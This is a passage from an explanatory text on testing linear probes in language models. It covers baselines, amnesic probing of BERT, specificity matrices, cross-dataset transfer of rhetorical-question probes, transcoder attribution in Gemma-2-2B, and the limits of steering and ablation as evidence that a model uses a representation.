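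Even the input layer can encode a concept. Training gave Gemma similar vectors for "glorious" and "wonderful". Leung's perfect score at layer 0 is therefore evidence that the model has learned which adjectives are positive, but not that later layers compute sentiment. Whether that counts as representing sentiment depends on how strictly the researcher defines "representing".

The problem gets worse as the baseline gets stronger. A careful human reader also classifies from the text alone, and would perfectly separate most angry texts from sad ones. No probe could beat that reader, but it would be absurd to conclude that no network represents anger.

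The right baseline therefore depends on the claim. Word counts can test whether a model captures more than vocabulary, and another model's embeddings can test whether it has information that the other model lacks. Beating either baseline rules out only explanations based on features that baseline could use. The most informative texts are ones that a human reader would classify correctly but simple baselines cannot, such as Leung's negated adjectives.

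## Testing whether a probe direction belongs to one concept and is used

Some researchers hold that a direction in activation space represents anger only if it tracks anger and not something else, and only if the model's later computation depends on it. By this standard, an anger probe that beat every text baseline would not be enough to show that the model represents anger, because decodability is at most a first step towards showing that either condition holds.

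Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nothing in the tree's growth depends on the count, so it would be odd to say that the tree represents its age. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property (information), the model must use that information (use), and it must be possible for the part to represent the property incorrectly (misrepresentation).

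The third criterion distinguishes a direction that represents a concept from one that merely correlates with it. For example, a friendly text might produce an activation on the angry side of a probe's boundary. If the model then replies as it would to an angry person, the activation has misrepresented the text, but if it replies normally, only the probe was wrong.

### Properties that a task does not need

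Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes properties that its training task doesn't need. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. They made a similar version with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects.

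They then used a small nonlinear classifier to probe the trained networks for the property they had held constant, testing on new sentences in which it varied. This table gives the range of accuracies across four network designs; chance accuracy is 50%.

| Property | Trained on mixed sentences | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80.4% to 82.9% | 78.4% to 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 76.6% to 81.5% | 75.7% to 79.5% |
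| Number of the object | 72.7% to 76.1% | 72.4% to 75.5% |

Removing any reason for the model to use tense barely changed how well a probe could decode it. This agrees with the earlier experiment, in which a network trained to detect orientation also kept information about colour.

Most of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on a large corpus, and not from the training task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on the full dataset, probe accuracy for tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%, which is still above chance.

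The distinction matters for large language models because they are pretrained on almost every kind of text. A property that is useless for one task was probably useful for predicting words somewhere else, so researchers should expect to decode many properties that the task under study doesn't need.

### Removing a property and measuring the effect

A more direct test of use is to remove the property and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts words. They only considered properties that a probe could decode, and removed each one as follows:

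1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation. With a single weight vector w, this means replacing h with h − (w·h)w/‖w‖².
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until its accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure the accuracy.

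Removing many directions can damage a model regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. With no directions removed, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. This accuracy is high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
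|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe for the start of a phrase was 26 points more accurate than guessing, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Removing named-entity information lowered word prediction accuracy by 11 points, even though the probe for it beat guessing by only 7. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. With only six properties, however, even a strong correlation could easily have gone undetected.

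The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing than Elazar and colleagues suggest. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Removing random directions accounts for 82 of the 87 points lost. They also gave the model the correct labels back and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for the other five properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had destroyed other information too.

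The phrase-boundary result also depends on the task. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's original training, BERT's accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about the ends of phrases lowered this to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it suggests that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries to guess a missing word. The researchers acknowledge that earlier layers may also have used the boundaries before the information was removed. A finding that the model doesn't use a property therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

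### The scores a specific probe should give

Researchers can test whether a direction is specific to a concept without asking whether the model uses it. For an anger probe, the tests are:

1. Train the probe, then freeze its weights, layer and token position.
2. Apply it to texts labelled for other concepts and compute an AUROC for each concept.
3. Apply it to angry and non-angry texts from a new source.
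4. Compare angry texts with each close distractor separately, such as irritation, contempt and calm reports of someone else's anger.
5. Train a second anger probe on a different dataset, and compare both the directions and the rankings they produce.

Step 2 produces a matrix of scores. Suppose that a set of sentences varies independently in tense (past or present), voice (active or passive) and sentiment (positive, neutral or negative), with all values equally common. Perfectly specific probes would give these AUROCs:

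| Probe | Past tense | Passive voice | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Passive voice | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The two values of 0.25 are expected. A probe for positive sentiment ranks every negative sentence below every positive one, and if it responds only to positive sentiment, it can't tell negative sentences from neutral ones. Its AUROC for detecting negative sentences is therefore 0.25, the average of 0 against positive sentences and 0.5 against neutral ones. A probe should score 0.5 on an unrelated concept, so a score of 0.2 is as much a sign of overlap as one of 0.8.

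The concepts have to be independent in the test set, or even a perfect probe for one concept will appear to overlap with others. If 70% of science sentences and 30% of other sentences have positive sentiment, a perfect detector of positive sentiment has an AUROC of 0.70 for detecting science.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* met this condition by generating sentences from a grammar and labelling each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Its probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B scored high on their own concepts and at chance on unrelated ones. They scored below chance on competing values of the same concept, which fits the matrix, although the paper measures accuracy instead of AUROC.

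The researchers then made positive sentences more common among the training sentences about science, while keeping the test sentences balanced. The probes' scores stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5 between the two concepts and fell above that. This is encouraging for datasets in which concepts are moderately correlated, but less so for the many datasets in which each category comes from its own source, because the correlation between source and label is then 1.

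Even the ideal matrix covers only the concepts the researcher included. One of the grammar's positive sentences is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." A classifier that detected words like "brilliant" could produce the same row of scores. The matrix shows that the sentiment probe doesn't detect tense, voice or domain, but it doesn't rule out that the probe detects only vocabulary.

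### Close distractors and pooled scores

A one-versus-rest test can be almost as easy as a pairwise one if "the rest" contains only distant categories. Pooling the distractors also hides failures. Suppose that an anger probe has an AUROC of 1.0 against each of nine distant emotions and 0.6 against irritation. If all ten distractors are equally common, the pooled AUROC is

(9 × 1.0 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.96

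This looks excellent, although the probe can barely tell anger from irritation.

The distractors also have to cover the other things the probe is likely to be detecting. Texts expressing irritation test whether the probe is specific to anger or responds to other negative emotions too. A calm report of someone else's anger shares many words with an angry text, so it tests whether the probe responds to the topic. A probe could pass one test and fail the other.

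### Probes that agree on the label but not on the ranking

If two datasets contain the same concept, a probe specific to that concept and trained on one dataset should also work on the other, and it should rank the texts there much as a probe trained on them would. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* tested this on questions from Twitter and Reddit, using Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Logistic regression probes had AUROCs of about 0.80 to 0.90 on the dataset they were trained on and about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other. Many researchers would take this transfer as evidence of a shared representation.

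But the directions from the two datasets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.4. This isn't conclusive by itself, because two directions can have a low cosine similarity and still rank texts almost identically. The correlation between the scores from directions u and v is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along two others. Let u be (0.5, 0.87, 0) and v be (0.5, 0, 0.87). Their cosine similarity is 0.25, but their scores have a correlation of 0.97, because nearly all the variation is along the axis they share.

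The rankings are therefore the more important evidence, and they also differed. In the deeper layers, the transferred probe's ranking often correlated at about 0.5 or less with that of a probe trained on the target dataset. The researchers also compared the top 20% of texts under each probe using the Jaccard index, which is the number of texts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index was often below 0.2, which means that the two lists shared fewer than a third of their texts, compared with a fifth on average for two random lists.

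The top-scoring Reddit texts suggest what each direction detects. They tended to be long arguments that used rhetorical questions to introduce each step when scored with the direction learned from Reddit, and short quips and questions with a particular form when scored with the direction learned from Twitter. The top text under the Twitter direction ranked only 230th under the Reddit direction, and the second was labelled as a genuine request for information.

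The paper concludes that rhetorical questions have several representations that emphasise different cues. The results fit that conclusion, though text length may explain part of the difference between the directions. The top 1% of texts averaged 189 tokens under the Reddit direction and 126 under the Twitter direction. The paper treats length as a rough indicator of how much surrounding argument a direction responds to, but a direction that partly detected length itself would produce the same pattern.

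### Accurate probes that detect the surroundings

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also compared the directions of their image probes trained on false positives with the directions of ordinary probes. The average cosine similarity was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms. The ordinary probes had apparently learned many of the same incidental cues as the probes trained on false positives. For instance, a direction for cars also responded to roads and vegetation.

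To measure how much the probes relied on the background, the researchers replaced the background of each test image with a random one that did not contain the concept. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where chance is 50%. A probe trained to respond to the part of the image containing the object fell only from 63% to 59%. Someone choosing a probe by its accuracy on the original images would have picked the one that depended more on the background.

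The fall to 55% probably overstates that dependence, because pasting an object onto an unrelated background makes an unusual image, and the network may process the object itself less well. No probe in the comparison exceeded 61% on these images, even those designed to focus on the object.

The ordinary directions still had some connection to their concepts. Moving an activation along the direction for dogs raised the network's predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes. A probe direction can therefore mix a concept with its usual surroundings.

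### What contributes to a sentiment probe's score

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced a probe's score back through the model that produced the activations. They used a transcoder, a second network that replaces a model's feedforward layers with many features, only a few of which are active at once. They could then calculate how much each feature contributed to the probe's score on a given prompt, and look at the texts that activated that feature.

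Palit and colleagues trained a sentiment probe on film reviews and examined it in Gemma-2-2B. The feature most informative about the probe's score appeared in 87 of 100 cases, and its activation was nearly identical on positive and negative prompts. They suggest that it detects the kind of text rather than the sentiment. Another important feature responded to positive superlatives, but also to the same words in factual names.

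The probe can still separate positive reviews from negative ones, because a feature that adds the same amount to both groups leaves their ranking unchanged. Such a feature can also explain why the probe scores some prompts higher than others regardless of sentiment, which is how the researchers measured informativeness. This matters little when all the texts are film reviews, but in a mixture of reviews and other texts, a neutral review could outrank a positive email because the probe responds partly to whether a text is a review.

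The features behind the other probes were often similarly narrow. Two features in the first layer carried most of the toxicity signal, one responding to insults about intelligence and the other to strong expletives and slurs. The most informative feature for truthfulness responded to place names, which makes sense because the false statements included wrong capitals. The multi-step reasoning questions and the simple factual ones came from different datasets, and one feature that appeared for 71 reasoning prompts and no factual ones responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual".

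These descriptions come from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so they may miss what it does on other texts. The transcoder also only approximates the model. Unlike an AUROC, the method still identifies specific alternative explanations that a researcher can test with new texts.

### Steering and ablation as tests of use

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by intervening on its activations. Marks and Tegmark did this by steering, and Keeman did it by patching. Steering replaces an activation h with h + αu, where u is a direction and α sets the strength. In ablation, researchers remove a direction or switch off a feature and see whether a behaviour disappears.

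A successful intervention is good evidence that something at that location affects the output. But steering can also work with a direction that encodes nothing about the input. Suppose that a later layer raises the probability of the word "happy" in proportion to v·h. After steering, this becomes

v·h + α(v·u)

The change depends only on how far u points along v. If a researcher chooses u = v near the end of the model, the model will write "happy" more often, even if the activations of happy and unhappy texts do not differ along u. Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model normally uses the direction to carry information about emotion.

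Ablation can also miss a representation that the model uses. Suppose a model stores anger in two places and a later neuron fires if either is active. Removing one copy doesn't change the behaviour, because either copy is enough to produce it. The repeated ablation in *Amnesic Probing* removes linear copies in one layer, but not copies at other layers or token positions, and nonlinear copies could also survive. Small tests also have low power, as in the steering experiment on kinds of reasoning.

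Palit and colleagues used ablation to compare the features behind a probe's score with those behind the model's next token. The results for the toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B were:

| Features switched off | Probe score | Prompts with a different next token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Those behind the probe score only | 41.3 | 0% |
| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% |

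The paper concludes that representing a concept and generating text rely on separate mechanisms, but the two evidently overlap. Switching off the features that appeared in both traces lowered the probe score by even more than switching off the probe-only features did, and also changed the next token in 38% of prompts (67% for truthfulness). The middle rows seem to support separate mechanisms, but they are less informative because the researchers chose those features for appearing in only one of the two traces. It is unsurprising that features absent from the next token's trace rarely changed it.

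The next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour. When a model detects abuse in a message, its reply might begin with "I" whether or not it goes on to object, and the difference might appear only several words later.

### Steering one concept and moving others

*From Isolation to Entanglement* tested whether features specific to one concept also affect only that concept. It used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Most of its SAE features were specific to one concept by measures of correlation. The researchers then increased the feature most correlated with each label and used a probe on the final layer to measure how much every label changed.

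Steering generally increased the target label, but it also changed many others. Across the SAE designs and models, the effect on the target label averaged 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on all labels of unrelated concepts. With seven to nine unrelated labels in each case, a typical one changed roughly 15% to 50% as much as the target.

Interactions between features can't explain these side effects. When the researchers steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects. A feature can therefore respond to a single concept in the input and still affect several in the output. The researchers steered SAE features rather than the probes' directions, so the experiment doesn't show that those directions would have the same side effects.

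### Behaviour without the expected features

In the 2026 conference paper *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla reasons that if a steering vector works because it encodes a concept, then rewriting it in terms of SAE features should include the feature for that concept. Shukla tested this on 950 concepts, using four methods of making steering vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT.

The concept's feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, or about four in 950. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests. Some vectors aligned with SAE features, but mostly with features for formatting and syntax. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour came from gradient-based training, and they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

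How much this shows depends on whether an SAE feature is the right standard for a concept, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, classifiers usually kept improving noticeably until they had about ten SAE features, even for concepts as simple as sentiment. A steering vector could therefore encode a concept through features other than the one with the matching label. Ordinary probes also recovered the known concepts better than SAEs did, unless the concepts were very strongly correlated in the training data. Disagreement with an SAE feature is therefore a poor reason to reject a probe direction.

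The same paper cites Arad and colleagues, who found that the SAE features that detect a concept in the input barely overlap with those that control it in the output. A good steering vector should resemble the features that control the output. If Shukla's concept features mainly detect the concept, the low recovery rate may reflect this difference, and the model may still represent the concept well.

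Shukla's result is still strong evidence against the simple view that each concept has one direction that both detects and controls it. It also shows why a large behavioural effect shouldn't count as evidence that a vector encodes its intended concept. But it can't show that the vectors encode no concept, because that would require a more reliable list of the model's concepts than current SAEs provide.

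### Whether use is too strict a requirement

Defenders of ordinary probing can reply that many questions are only about what information is present. Someone monitoring a model for toxic input needs a reliable signal, whether or not the model uses it to choose its next word. Palit and colleagues describe a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues neutrally. The model may correctly predict the word "removed" while its activations still encode the abuse. Requiring the toxicity signal to affect the next word would exclude the information that a monitor needs.

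It's also nearly impossible to show that a model never uses a piece of information. An ablation tests only particular tasks, and the information may matter for others. Removing phrase-boundary information from BERT made no difference when the word was visible, but made a small difference when the word was hidden. If a model had to use information in order to represent it, the same activations might count as representing phrase boundaries in one experiment but not in the other.

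A claim that a model encodes a concept doesn't have to include a claim that the model uses it. Activations can contain information about phrase boundaries even when a particular prediction doesn't depend on them. Researchers can avoid most of the dispute over whether encoding requires use by saying which of the two they mean. Use becomes essential when someone claims to explain the model's behaviour, for example by saying that it refused a request because it recognised the request as harmful.

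A probe used only for monitoring still needs to be specific to its concept. A toxicity monitor that mainly detects slurs will raise false alarms on harassment reports that quote them and miss threats written in polite language. Its users may not care whether the model relies on the same signal, but they need to know whether the monitor detects toxicity or just the words that usually accompany it.
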